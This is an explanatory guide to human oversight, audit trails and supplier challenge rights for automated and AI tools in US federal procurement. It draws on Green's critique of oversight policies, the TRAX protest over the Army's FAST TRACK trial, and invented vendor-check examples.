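Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

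Green argues first that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves every decision. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, and US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, often in harmful ways. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

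Green then argues that the rules make it easier for governments to adopt poor tools. A promise that a person will make the final decision creates "a false sense of security", and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If a tool needs many overrides to be safe, Green writes, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

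In procurement, for example, an agency might buy a supplier risk score despite doubts about it, because the contracting officer signs the determination. If the score then led to a wrongful rejection, managers could blame the officer for failing to catch an error they already suspected.

The best reply to Green comes from a study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals to see whether the workers noticed.

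Workers often caught mistaken scores, particularly scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30 percent of the rest. Later visits to the families suggest that the workers judged well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

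The workers did less well when a score was too high. Above a certain level of risk, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases the software placed above that level, and 57 percent of those it placed there by mistake. Some of those investigations may still have been justified, since workers investigated about 45 percent of calls overall. But they seem to have been better at spotting risks the software missed than at dismissing false alarms, and in vendor screening, sound suppliers lose contracts because of false alarms.

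De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. Workers had the call and the county's records, which often held the correct data. They had time to look and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Because the study was retrospective, it couldn't test how much each feature contributed.

Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but thinks most of the other evidence points the other way. He would keep people in decisions, but he wants agencies to show in writing that a tool is suitable for a high-stakes decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The Allegheny study is a good example of the evidence he asks for, although it came after the county had adopted the tool.

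His objection seems weaker for a bot that copies exclusion records, because an officer can open the record and check whether it is for the right company. It is stronger for a score that predicts whether a firm will fail, because the officer has no record to check the prediction against. In either case, an agency shouldn't count the officer as a safeguard until it has tested the tool and the officers together. Requiring public approval for every copying bot would be excessive, but publishing the test results would be reasonable.

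### What five review designs cost

The table shows how many hours five ways of strengthening review might add to the basic ten-minute review in an office with 6,400 checks a year. The hours are illustrative.

| Design | Assumed work | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the tool's flags or score | 640 files, 5 minutes each | 53 |
| Repeat a random sample of passes by hand | 300 files, 1 hour each | 300 |
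| Give reasons for agreement as well as override | 6,400 files, 2 minutes each | 213 |
| Plant known errors | 128 files, 30 minutes each | 64 |
| Use a second reviewer for adverse findings | 60 proposed rejections, 30 minutes each | 30 |

Agencies can have reviewers read the records and write a provisional finding before they see the software's. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it helped people work with algorithms. A reviewer can get around it by writing "no obvious concerns" every time and waiting for the score. It also doesn't catch records the software failed to fetch, because the reviewer starts from the same files.

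Officers review every vendor the tool flags and a random sample of those it clears. For the sample, they have to repeat each search from the beginning, because the tool's files leave out whatever it missed. A sample of 300 will probably expose a widespread fault, such as a sign-in page that blocks every search, but it is much less likely to catch rare misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 vendors, five of the 9,410 vendors the tool cleared should have been flagged, and a random sample of 300 would have about a one-in-seven chance of including any of those five.

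If reviewers have to explain only their overrides in writing, agreeing with the tool is the quickest way to finish a file. Requiring reasons for every decision removes that incentive, but it can produce thousands of notes that say "reviewed and concur". A better form requires reviewers to enter a fact from the source records, such as the date of the latest performance review.

**Planted errors** are known mistakes that the agency adds to practice copies of files to see whether reviewers catch them. One example is an exclusion that belongs to a firm with a similar name. This is the only one of the five designs that directly measures how many errors reviewers notice. If an office's 50 reviewers catch 96 of 128 planted errors in a year, its catch rate is 75 percent, but each person sees only two or three, too few to judge anyone individually. Reviewers may learn to recognise the practice files,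 and easy errors will make them look better than they are. The agency must also keep the false record out of the real contract file, where it could harm a supplier.

**A second reviewer** mainly protects suppliers from false flags. If each reviewer independently misses one false flag in five, both will miss only one in 25. The second reviewer should start with the records, because a reviewer who starts with the first one's conclusion isn't independent. Requiring a second review can also tempt a busy officer to clear a doubtful firm to avoid the extra step, which is another reason to check a sample of the cleared firms.

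An office doesn't need to apply every design to every file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person reviewing each case above a certain value and lighter monitoring for the rest. The hospital agency could start with the second reviewer and checks on a sample of passes, which together cover wrongful rejections and missed problems.

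### Signs of empty review

*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much work or the output reads fluently.

Approvals made within seconds are the easiest sign of cursory review to detect, since nobody can read six files in eight seconds. A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, so logging which source records the reviewer opened is more useful. Reasons copied from the tool are another warning sign, and copied passages are part of TRAX's dispute with the Army. A reviewer who checked the source might still use the same short phrase as the tool, such as "no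 exclusions found", but would be unlikely to repeat the tool's factual errors.

Asking reviewers whether they were careful won't establish whether their review was effective. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers wearing eye-tracking glasses worked with an AI agent on six tasks, some of which contained planted defects. The study separately measured how thorough the programmers felt, what they did to check the work, and whether they fixed a hidden defect. A contracting officer could likewise feel confident and open every record, yet miss that one belongs to the wrong company.

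A near-zero override rate looks like the clearest sign of all, but by itself it proves nothing. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 files, and the tool is wrong in 20 of them:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Reviewer C disagrees with the tool most often and has the worst results. If the tool had been wrong only once in 1,000 files, a perfect reviewer would have overridden it once. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends examining correction rates together with the reasons, the time spent and a selection of cases.

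*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate, which is a better test. But it goes too far in claiming that someone who never overrides a tool that makes errors isn't reviewing. If 50 specialists share 6,400 checks a year equally, each handles 128. If the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, each specialist has a 28 percent chance of seeing no errors that year, and someone who sees none is right never to override the tool. Across the whole office, though, the tool would make about 64 errors. If nobody overrode any of them, the agency should pull the files and find out whether the reviewers had the records and time they needed to spot them.

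## Keeping an audit trail that shows how the decision was made

An audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider find out how a decision was made without asking the people involved, who may have left or may misremember. The records help only if they contain what the reviewers saw. A signed memo and some screenshots don't show which version of the software ran, whether a search failed, or who read the result before the officer signed.

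### Recording the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out a systematic way to decide what to record. It starts from English administrative law, under which judges mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, and seldom whether the decision was right. An official must consider everything relevant, ignore what is irrelevant, get the facts right, and not hand the whole decision to someone else. A judge can check most of this without understanding how a model works, if there are records of what went into the software, what came out, and what the official did with the output.

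Cobbe and colleagues call a process "reviewable" if its records make that kind of check possible. Their framework covers decisions about companies as well as people, and it includes software that only supplies information to a human decision-maker. It has four stages, which the hospital agency could apply to its screening tool like this:

| Stage | Steps in the framework | What the agency might keep |
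|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the tool | Why it wanted the tool, the contract, and the tests the tool had to pass |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | For a statistical risk score, which past suppliers it learned from; for a copying bot, its matching rules and test results |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | A record of each vendor check and what happened afterwards |
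| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Which searches the auditors repeated, what they found, and what the agency released to whom |

The agency can write most of the first two rows once for each version of the tool, but the third row needs an entry for every decision.

For that entry, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedures. A policy requiring officers to open every source record isn't evidence that an officer opened one in a particular case. They also suggest recording how the software presented its output, because an officer may react differently to a risk score in red at the top of the screen than to the same score on page nine.

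Two reasons not to record everything are that it can take a lot of storage and that investigators can't find what matters in a huge pile of logs. The storage problem is minor for a vendor check. NIST's bot would produce 38,400 files a year at six files for each of 6,400 checks, and they would fit on a memory stick if each were one megabyte. Finding the right file is harder, so the agency should index its records by vendor, purchase and tool version.

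An incomplete audit trail can also lead investigators to the wrong cause. If the agency logs which pages an officer opened but not which searches failed, every record the officer missed will look like carelessness.

Cobbe and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about records, but they do not prescribe a form of record or test one in a working agency. The framework also comes from a legal system with no general duty to give reasons. In the US, a contracting officer who rejects a firm must state the grounds, so the record needs the officer's reasons as well as the history of the process.

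### A record for Calder Ridge

The record of one decision can fit on a page. This example covers the check on Calder Ridge, the invented glove supplier, with invented dates and staff.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Calder Ridge Medical is responsible, for the purchase of 100,000 boxes of gloves |
| Tool and version | Vendor-check bot, version 3.2; no language model |
| Inputs and retrieval times | September 14, 2026. SAM.gov exclusions, 9:02 a.m.: search completed, no match. Integrity records, 9:03 a.m.: sign-in page, search not completed. Parent company, 9:04 a.m.: field blank |
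| Rules | Rule set 12: search by exact identifier; flag any active exclusion or integrity record |
| Output | Memo with no flags, 9:06 a.m.; copy attached exactly as sent |
| Who received it | R. Hale, contract specialist, 9:06 a.m.; M. Dunn, contracting officer, 1:40 p.m., with Hale's notes |
| What they checked | Hale compared the name and address with the offer, searched the integrity records by hand and found one termination for default, searched the parent company and found nothing, and read three performance reviews. Dunn questioned the firm and phoned the official who ended the contract, the firm's bank and its second manufacturer |
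| Decision and reasons | Responsible, September 17. A flood caused the default and a second factory reduces the risk. The firm was slow to warn its customer, so Dunn will require weekly delivery reports |
| Faults reported | Hale told the bot's owner about the sign-in page, September 14, 9:40 a.m. |

Dunn, the officer, approved the firm on evidence that the bot never found. Anyone who saw only that the bot found no problems and Dunn approved the firm would assume that Dunn had accepted the memo. To know how much its officers add to the tool's work, an agency needs the row on what they checked.

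The retrieval times protect the staff. If another agency had entered an exclusion for Calder Ridge at three that afternoon, Hale could show that it wasn't there at 9:02. Searching again later wouldn't prove this, because the website shows only the current status. The agency therefore has to save what the bot retrieved, not just a link to the page. The Corpus Christi depot couldn't explain some of its bad parts forecasts because its planning system had overwritten the data behind them. For the same reason, the agency needs to save a copy of the glove forecast's input data.

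If a language model had written a summary for Hale, the record would also need the model's name and version, its settings and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions the software adds. The agency would have to keep the summary too, because a language model, unlike a simple rule, may give different wording or a different conclusion when someone reruns it on the saved inputs.

Software can fill in most of these rows, leaving staff to write what they checked and why they decided as they did. They should write this at the time, because records made after a dispute begins are less convincing, even when everyone is honest. The Army recently had to rely on such records in court.

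### The Army's test of FAST TRACK

In May 2025 the Army asked for proposals to provide engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It received three. Mission capability, meaning how well a bidder would staff and run the work, counted for more than any other factor. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results for the two bidders in the later dispute:

| | TRAX | Southwest Range Services |
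|---|---|---|
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |
| Mission capability overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: one significant strength, two strengths | Outstanding: two significant strengths, four strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: two strengths, one weakness | Outstanding: three significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |

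The source selection authority chose Southwest Range, which held the existing contract, and concluded that its better proposal was worth paying $29.4 million, or about 7 percent, more than TRAX's price.

The evaluation board assigned TRAX one weakness, for planning to reassign existing staff by "mirroring" the range's own organisation. TRAX answered that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the error. GAO still denied the protest in May 2026. It called the error harmless because the source selection authority had not relied on the weakness when comparing the two proposals.

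GAO settled another of TRAX's complaints by reading Southwest Range's proposal. The Army had praised Southwest Range for planning to keep all of the current staff, and TRAX objected that the proposal promised only 97 percent. That figure described the start of Southwest Range's earlier contract, in December 2019, and another page set a goal of keeping the entire workforce. Anyone with the page numbers could check this. The criticism about mirroring had no such source, and according to TRAX, the Army never explained where it came from.

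TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. The company called the weakness "a classic AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model had made up. Federal News Network reports that the Army had said the source selection authority did not use AI, but TRAX complained that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board had. GAO's published decision does not mention AI.

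A National Law Review article on the court's opinion describes what emerged in the lawsuit. The Army had asked an analyst to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for possible use in future purchases. The analyst used it to evaluate each of the three live proposals. The government at first told the court that the evaluation board had looked at only one of the resulting reports and had found it "not useable". Witnesses then disclosed in supplemental declarations, which are formal written statements, that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

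With a distribution log, the government would have avoided that correction. The log might also have shown when the analyst produced the reports. The government claimed that the board had already finished its evaluations by then, but the court thought this unlikely because the board's final evaluation of one bidder overlapped so much with the AI report on the same bidder. The court had to infer the order of events from the wording because it lacked a saved file whose time could have shown it.

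### Considering a report and relying on it

In the opinion it publicly reissued on September 22, 2026, the court put the AI reports in the administrative record, the material before the agency when it decided. The government had argued that the reports did not belong there because no one had used them in the decision. The court included them because officials had considered them, whether or not they had relied on them.

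An official considers a report if they have it available and look at it while the decision is still open. They rely on it if they base the decision at least partly on it. A board member who reads an AI evaluation, thinks it poor and throws it away has considered it without relying on it. The court held that the board's low opinion of the output "has no bearing on whether it was considered".

National Law Review gives the court's three reasons. The reports assessed the actual proposals, so they were directly relevant to TRAX's claim. The analyst had probably produced them while the Army was still deciding. Decision-makers had also received them. For one bidder, the whole board had met to look at the output, but for TRAX and Southwest Range it was enough that the contracting officer and two board members had received the analyst's reports. An official may therefore have trouble keeping such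 a report out of the record, even if they received it and never opened it.

This test is broad and will sometimes bring in documents that made no difference, but a narrower one would be worse. If the record included only the reports that officials relied on, the agency would decide which reports those were, and neither the bidder nor the court could check its answer. Once the court had the FAST TRACK reports, it could compare them with the board's work. Several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI report on that bidder, which is hard to reconcile with the government's account of a failed test that nobody used.

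TRAX still lost. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range overlapped only minimally, and TRAX could not show that the AI caused any error in the findings it challenged. The court also refused to let the board's possible use of AI reduce its deference to the Army's findings. According to another article in National Law Review, the court wrote that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance on AI.

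The result seems fair on the evidence, though it leaves the mirroring criticism unexplained. FAST TRACK may not have caused it. A tired evaluator could instead have misread the proposal or mixed up two sets of notes. If the board had recorded who wrote each finding and which page it came from, the Army could have answered the hallucination claim before TRAX went to court.

The Court of Federal Claims is a trial court, not "a federal appellate court" as that second article calls it. Its judges aren't bound by one another's decisions, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Another judge could therefore treat AI reports differently until an appeal settles the question.

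On October 5, 2026, the court also issued a separate order seeking more information about the government's declarations, National Law Review reports. The article doesn't explain which statements concerned the court. The government had already had to add to its first account of who saw the reports, so the reliability of its account is an obvious question.

### What the ruling leaves agencies free to do

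The ruling makes it fairly clear that an agency facing a protest should expect to produce any AI assessment of the actual bids that officials received while deciding, if it bears on the protester's allegations. This applies even if the agency calls the tool experimental. The case was about evaluating proposals, but the same reasoning seems to cover vendor checks, so the bot's memo on Calder Ridge would belong in the record because Hale and Dunn both received it.

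The court did not forbid the use of AI or treat it as an error in itself. According to National Law Review, the decision also does not entitle bidders to every AI-related document or require agencies to preserve every AI analysis. This leaves a gap, because an agency could avoid producing a report by never saving it. Special Operations Command, for example, said it would not keep the report data from its evaluation tool.

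Deleting the output to avoid a dispute is risky. The Federal Records Act restricts the destruction of federal records, and an agency would have to show that the output wasn't one. The agency would also have less evidence to defend itself with. If FAST TRACK's report on TRAX had been deleted, the Army could not have shown how little of it matched the board's evaluation.

The person who selects the winner must document the reasons for the choice, including any judgment that a better proposal is worth a higher price. As the Yale Journal on Regulation essay explains, courts object when that official does no more than "parrot back" lists of strengths and weaknesses. Saving a tool's output therefore isn't enough, because even a perfect log would show only where such a list came from.

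An agency can lose a case because of poor documentation, even when AI is not in dispute. In January 2026, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an order by Army Aviation and Missile Command in a case brought by Eleit Technology. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, reports that the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for the court to review it. A losing bidder may therefore find it harder to challenge an agency's use of AI than its documentation, since TRAX needed to connect a specific error to the software, while Eleit needed to show that the Army's explanation was inadequate.

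### Whether keeping everything discourages testing

Agencies have a reasonable objection to keeping all these records. If every trial of a new tool can end up in a lawsuit, cautious managers will run fewer trials or not save the results. Either would hurt suppliers, because the agency would then buy tools it had not properly tested.

FAST TRACK's trial caused trouble mainly because the Army ran it on live proposals and sent the reports to people who were still choosing a winner. The Army could have tested the platform on purchases that were already closed, where a finished human evaluation was available for comparison and the output could not affect an award. An agency that needs to test on live proposals can give the job to someone with no part in the purchase and lock the output away until after the award. It should still log who opens the output, because the log is its best evidence that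 no decision-maker saw it.

Under that arrangement, board members, who are best placed to judge whether an AI evaluation is any good, would have to wait until the award to read it. This drawback seems minor, because the court's test doesn't prevent evaluators from learning about a tool, and waiting keeps the tool's evaluation from influencing theirs.

Companies worry that full records could expose their secrets to competitors. An AI report on three proposals may describe each bidder's prices, staffing and methods. US bid protests can already protect such information through protective orders. In the TRAX case, GAO's order let the parties' approved lawyers see confidential material but not share it with their clients. GAO's published decision replaces some details with "DELETED", including the name of the system that Southwest Range uses for training.

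A protective order works less well for a small firm that can't afford a lawyer, because the firm's own staff can't see the protected material. It also covers only what the parties exchange in the case. The agency still has to guard the original logs, which may hold the secrets of hundreds of bidders. Cobbe and colleagues recommend access controls, encryption, and a record of who has opened the logs.

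Keeping separate records for each bidder makes disclosure easier. If the agency asks a language model to compare three proposals in one prompt, the agency will have to remove two companies' secrets from the answer before showing the third company what the tool wrote about its proposal. Separate prompts and outputs avoid most of that work, though any direct comparison will still need redacting.

### Records that the tool's supplier holds

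An agency that buys an online screening service may have only the finished memo, while the supplier holds the prompt, the model version and the log of each run. Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to secure ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. They mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because another company owned the system and it was protected as intellectual property.

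Logs may also be deleted before a dispute reaches court. If FAST TRACK had been an outside service that deleted its logs after 90 days, the logs would probably have been gone by the time TRAX sued in late July, because the award came before GAO's review, which ended in mid-May. An agency should therefore require the tool's supplier to keep logs for as long as a protest or appeal is possible, and to stop deleting them as soon as a dispute begins.

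GSA's new AI contract clause helps with some of this. Contracting officers may use it before its October 19 effective date and may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own acquisition regulation that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. The clause covers AI features in document and productivity software but not tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It would not cover a bot that an agency's own staff built, because there is no contractor to bind.

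FedScoop reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias in the output, weakens safeguards, or makes the results less accurate. These notices are useful, but they don't provide a record of versions, because a supplier that believes its new model is better, or just different, would have no obvious duty to report the switch. The agency still needs the version number on each result.

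The clause also requires contractors to provide, on request, some documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The phrase comes from a 2025 executive order on the models that agencies may buy. Knowing how a supplier tests for bias could help an agency judge a tool in general, but it wouldn't help an officer find out what the tool produced about Calder Ridge on September 14.

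Neither FedScoop's report nor Will's describes a right to the logs of individual runs. The clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works. A log of an agency's prompts would probably fit that definition. But a duty to protect such information does not by itself require a supplier to keep it or hand it over, and a supplier could protect a log by deleting it. An officer should not assume that the agency has access to logs unless the full text of the clause grants it.

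The safer course is to write the access into the contract for the tool. The hospital agency could require the supplier to:

- attach the version, the time, the inputs and the full instructions to every result;
- let the agency download its logs in a form that it can read without the supplier's software;
- keep the logs for a stated period, including after the contract ends, and suspend deletion when the agency asks;
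- give notice before any change of model or matching rules, whether or not the supplier thinks it matters.

Suppliers may object to revealing their hidden instructions, which can be valuable. The contract could let them mark this material as confidential, so that the agency's auditors can read it and a court can protect it. Before accepting the tool, the agency should choose one vendor check from the trial period and ask the supplier for the complete record of it. If the supplier can't produce that record, it is unlikely to be able to produce one for a court a year later, after the model has changed twice.

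## Letting suppliers see, correct and challenge the result

Logs of a screening check help a supplier only if it can see them before another firm wins the contract. Suppose a small firm called Penrose Gloves bids on a $1 million glove order for military hospitals. It has made five deliveries to the Defense Department, all on time, but a warehouse clerk recorded one as 30 days late. Under the SPRS formula, that mistake cuts Penrose's delivery score from 100 to 85.6. Suppose the drop changes its rating from green to yellow.

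### Finding out about the tool

Penrose knows that the officer will look at its SPRS ratings because the solicitation includes the standard DFARS notice. The notice also explains where to find the ratings and the scoring manual. Anyone who reads the Army's published rules can learn that its officers use the DORA bot, but the rules don't show what the bot returned about a particular firm. A bidder at a civilian agency may get no notice at all.

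The best time for a supplier to ask about an automated tool is while the agency is still taking questions about the solicitation. The response to a Freedom of Information Act request usually comes too late for a protest, since agencies normally have 20 working days to respond and most protests to the Government Accountability Office are due within ten calendar days.

Disclosure also sets a deadline for objecting to a tool. GAO won't hear a complaint about the terms of a solicitation unless the firm files it before bids are due. If an agency discloses in a solicitation that AI will summarise the bids, a firm that considers the tool unfit for the job has to object by then, before it knows whether the tool will harm its bid. The firm can still complain later about a specific error in its own evaluation.

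### Correcting the late delivery

A new negative record in SPRS goes through a 14-day preview, during which only the supplier can see it, according to the contractor guide from SPRS (2025). It matters a great deal whether Penrose acts within those 14 days:

| When Penrose challenges the record | Can officers see it during the review? | Does it count in the score during the review? |
|---|---|---|
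| Within the 14-day preview | No | No |
| After the preview | Yes | Yes |

To challenge the record, Penrose opens its Summary Report, ticks a box beside the delivery, writes an explanation and attaches "objective quality evidence". This could be a government receiving report, a contract modification, or a signed and dated bill of lading, which Penrose has. Penrose should put all its evidence in one file, because SPRS allows only one attachment per record, according to its *Summary Report and Challenge Process for Contractor Tutorial*. It should also save a copy, because the system won't send one.

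A government official then upholds the challenge, denies it or asks for more information. A supplier can challenge the same record twice. If the official upholds Penrose's challenge, the record stays out of the score until corrected data arrive. But the challenge instructions set no deadline for the decision, so if Penrose misses the preview, the false record could still be lowering its score when the officer chooses a winner.

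A small firm could easily miss the preview, since the guide makes suppliers responsible for monitoring their own data. If Penrose logs in every 30 days and records can arrive on any day, it will see slightly fewer than half of them during the preview. Its account also becomes inactive after 60 days without use. An agency that builds a similar system should email the supplier as soon as a negative record arrives.

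Suppliers can use the procedure to correct records but not to challenge the formula, so Penrose can't use it to argue that one late delivery in five should lower its score by less than 14 points. Records from other systems, such as performance reviews, have to be corrected in those systems. Penrose should therefore also send the bill of lading directly to the contracting officer, who can consider other relevant information and decide how much weight to give the rating.

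### Commenting on reviews and integrity records

Under the codified FAR, a contractor has 14 calendar days to comment on a new CPARS review. After that, buyers at other agencies can see the review even if the contractor hasn't replied. If the contractor disputes the rating, someone above the contracting officer reviews the disagreement, but the agency makes the final decision. CPARS guidance encourages the two sides to talk during the contract, which is a better time to settle a disagreement about a delivery date.

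Firms can also post comments on their integrity records, and the comments stay with the record. If a firm objects within seven days that a new record contains information exempt from public release, the official who posted it must take it down while the agency decides. Neither kind of comment changes the underlying record, so software that copies only the rating or the termination will omit the firm's response. A buyer should check that its tool retrieves the comments too.

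A firm can also bring a formal claim that a performance review was unfair, but the claim can reach a court or an appeals board long after the government has made its purchase.

### Answering before a rejection

US law gives a firm no general right to reply before an officer finds it nonresponsible. The officer must ask for more information when certain integrity records turn up, but an officer worried about a low delivery score may decide without asking.

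The protection is stronger if the officer doubts the firm's honesty. In *Old Dominion Dairy* (1980), a dairy company had lost military contracts because of accusations about its integrity. A federal appeals court held that the government had to tell the company about the charges as soon as possible, so that it could respond before suffering further harm. An agency could therefore have a duty to notify a firm if a tool labels it a fraud risk, but not if the tool only reports late deliveries.

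Because Penrose is a small business, a nonresponsibility finding also has to go to the Small Business Administration, a step with no equivalent for large firms. The administration has 15 business days to act, unless the two agencies agree to a longer period, and Penrose has to apply and supply evidence of its finances, capacity and record. Penrose can then show the bill of lading to someone who hasn't already relied on the score and whose certificate would bind the agency.

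An agency can't avoid the referral by calling the rejection something else. GAO has long treated a pass/fail rejection of a small firm for lack of experience or capacity as a responsibility finding. If software automatically rejects every small firm that scores below 60, the agency has arguably made a series of findings that it should have referred.

But the referral doesn't help a firm that comes second. The officer could find Penrose responsible and still prefer a rival with a green rating. Penrose would then lose the contract because of the false record, and the Small Business Administration would not be involved.

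### When rejections add up to an exclusion

A wrong finding can spread because *Subpart 5109.1* of AFARS, the Army's supplement to the FAR, requires contracting officers to send a copy of every nonresponsibility determination to the official who handles suspension and debarment. If that official proposes to debar Penrose, the company gets formal notice and 30 days to respond. A debarment normally lasts no more than three years.

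An agency that keeps rejecting a firm without using this procedure can deprive the firm of those protections. This is unlawful, and US courts and GAO call it de facto debarment. To prove it, the firm generally has to show that the agency either said it would not do business with the firm or made a systematic effort to reject the firm's bids. One or two rejections based on current evidence are not usually enough.

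This test works better against a hostile official than against a faulty database. Suppose three buying offices each reject Penrose because of the same false record. No one has decided to exclude it, and each officer may have acted in good faith, but Penrose has still lost three contracts. Its position is stronger if it sends every office the bill of lading and they still reject it, because they can no longer claim not to have known about the error.

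Agencies also need a documented reason for dropping a firm from a single competition. In August 2026, GAO ruled for FusionEdge Solutions after US Citizenship and Immigration Services reopened a supplier selection but considered only one of FusionEdge's rivals. According to National Law Review's *When “Corrective Action” Isn’t* (2026), the agency claimed it had already found FusionEdge unworthy of a third award, but GAO found no such decision in the record. The case didn't involve software, but an agency whose tool silently removes an eligible bidder would also struggle to produce a reason.

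### Debriefing and protest

Suppose Penrose loses the order. It has four main routes, with limits that vary somewhat by type of purchase:

| Route | Usual time limit | What Penrose can get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debriefing | Request within 3 days of the award notice | An account of its bid's weaknesses and answers to relevant questions | No point-by-point comparison with rivals |
| Protest to the agency | 10 days after learning the grounds | A decision, ideally within 35 days | The agency reviews its own work |
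| Protest to GAO | 10 days after learning the grounds, or after a required debriefing | A recommendation within 100 days | Penrose needs specific, credible allegations at the start |
| Court of Federal Claims | No fixed short deadline, though delay weakens the case | A fresh review and a binding order | Penrose needs a lawyer and must ask the court to halt the contract |

The debriefing is the natural time to ask about software. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* (2026) suggests asking what AI evaluations or summaries the agency created, who received them, and how officials checked them against the proposals and the solicitation. Penrose should also ask whether the delivery record affected the decision.

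Even experienced firms miss the deadlines. A GAO protest automatically pauses the contract only if GAO notifies the agency within ten days of the award or five days of a required debriefing, whichever is later. Penrose could therefore protest on the eighth day after its debriefing, in time for a ruling but too late for the automatic pause. In defence purchases, bidders can send follow-up questions after the debriefing, which keeps it open until the agency answers. If a bidder sends none, the five days run from the debriefing, according to JD Supra.

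Some debriefings don't extend the protest deadline. Mondaq's *Don't Wait* describes a firm that lost an architecture and engineering contract in 2012, asked three times for a debriefing, and protested 27 days after learning that the agency preferred another firm. GAO dismissed the protest as late because its rules don't count such contracts as "competitive proposals". Suppliers often can't protest smaller orders under existing contracts to GAO.

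When a small firm is found nonresponsible, GAO also mostly leaves the question to the Small Business Administration. So Penrose is more likely to need GAO if it lost on a comparison of ratings.

### Attacking a rival's clean result

Now suppose that Penrose's record is fine, but the tool missed a terminated contract in the winner's record. Penrose will find this error much harder to challenge than its own rejection.

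GAO generally won't review a finding that a competitor is responsible. It makes exceptions if the winner failed a specific standard in the solicitation, or if there is evidence that the officer unreasonably ignored available, relevant information or broke the law. This reluctance is sensible because the officer is predicting whether a supplier will perform, and the agency suffers if the prediction is wrong. But the protester also has little evidence to use, because the officer doesn't have to write out reasons for approving a winner and Penrose can't see the winner's ratings or reviews.

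The Federal Aviation Administration's own protest office showed similar caution in 2026. Cavan Solutions had persuaded the agency to remove a competitor over a conflict of interest, then asked the office to assess whether that competitor was fit for future awards. The office declined and left any further action to the agency, as National Law Review's *FAA’s “No-Protest” Clause Struck Down* (2026) reports. But it ruled that a contract clause barring protests was unenforceable, so the agency can't shield a tool from challenge by having suppliers sign away their right to protest.

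A protester often has a better chance challenging how the agency evaluated the winner's past performance. In *Chugach*, the Navy awarded a base support contract worth nearly $100 million to a firm that had recently received a marginal quality rating for cleaning another base. The Navy's evaluation didn't mention that rating, although the official who signed the review sat on the three-person evaluation board. GAO denied Chugach's protest, accepting that the cleaning contract was too small to be relevant. On August 17, 2026, the Court of Federal Claims disagreed and ordered the Navy to cancel the award, according to Mondaq's *Recent Court Decision Highlights Effectiveness Of “Second Bite” Protests* (2026).

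The court relied on the "too close at hand" doctrine, under which an agency can't ignore important information its evaluators already have. It isn't clear how far the doctrine extends to software. If a bot retrieved the bad review and the officer never opened it, the information was arguably at hand. If the bot failed to retrieve it, the agency could say that nobody on the board knew about it, and the protester would have to argue that someone should have looked.

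### Proving that the error mattered

A protester has to prove that the agency made an error and that the error caused prejudice, meaning harm to the protester's chance of winning. Both GAO and the court ask whether the firm would have had a substantial chance of the award without the error. The firm doesn't have to show that it would have won.

For example, if Penrose bid $990,000 and the officer chose a rival's $1 million bid because the rival had a better rating, correcting Penrose's rating could well have changed the result. If four other green-rated firms had bid less than Penrose, the false record probably made no difference, and Penrose would lose the protest.

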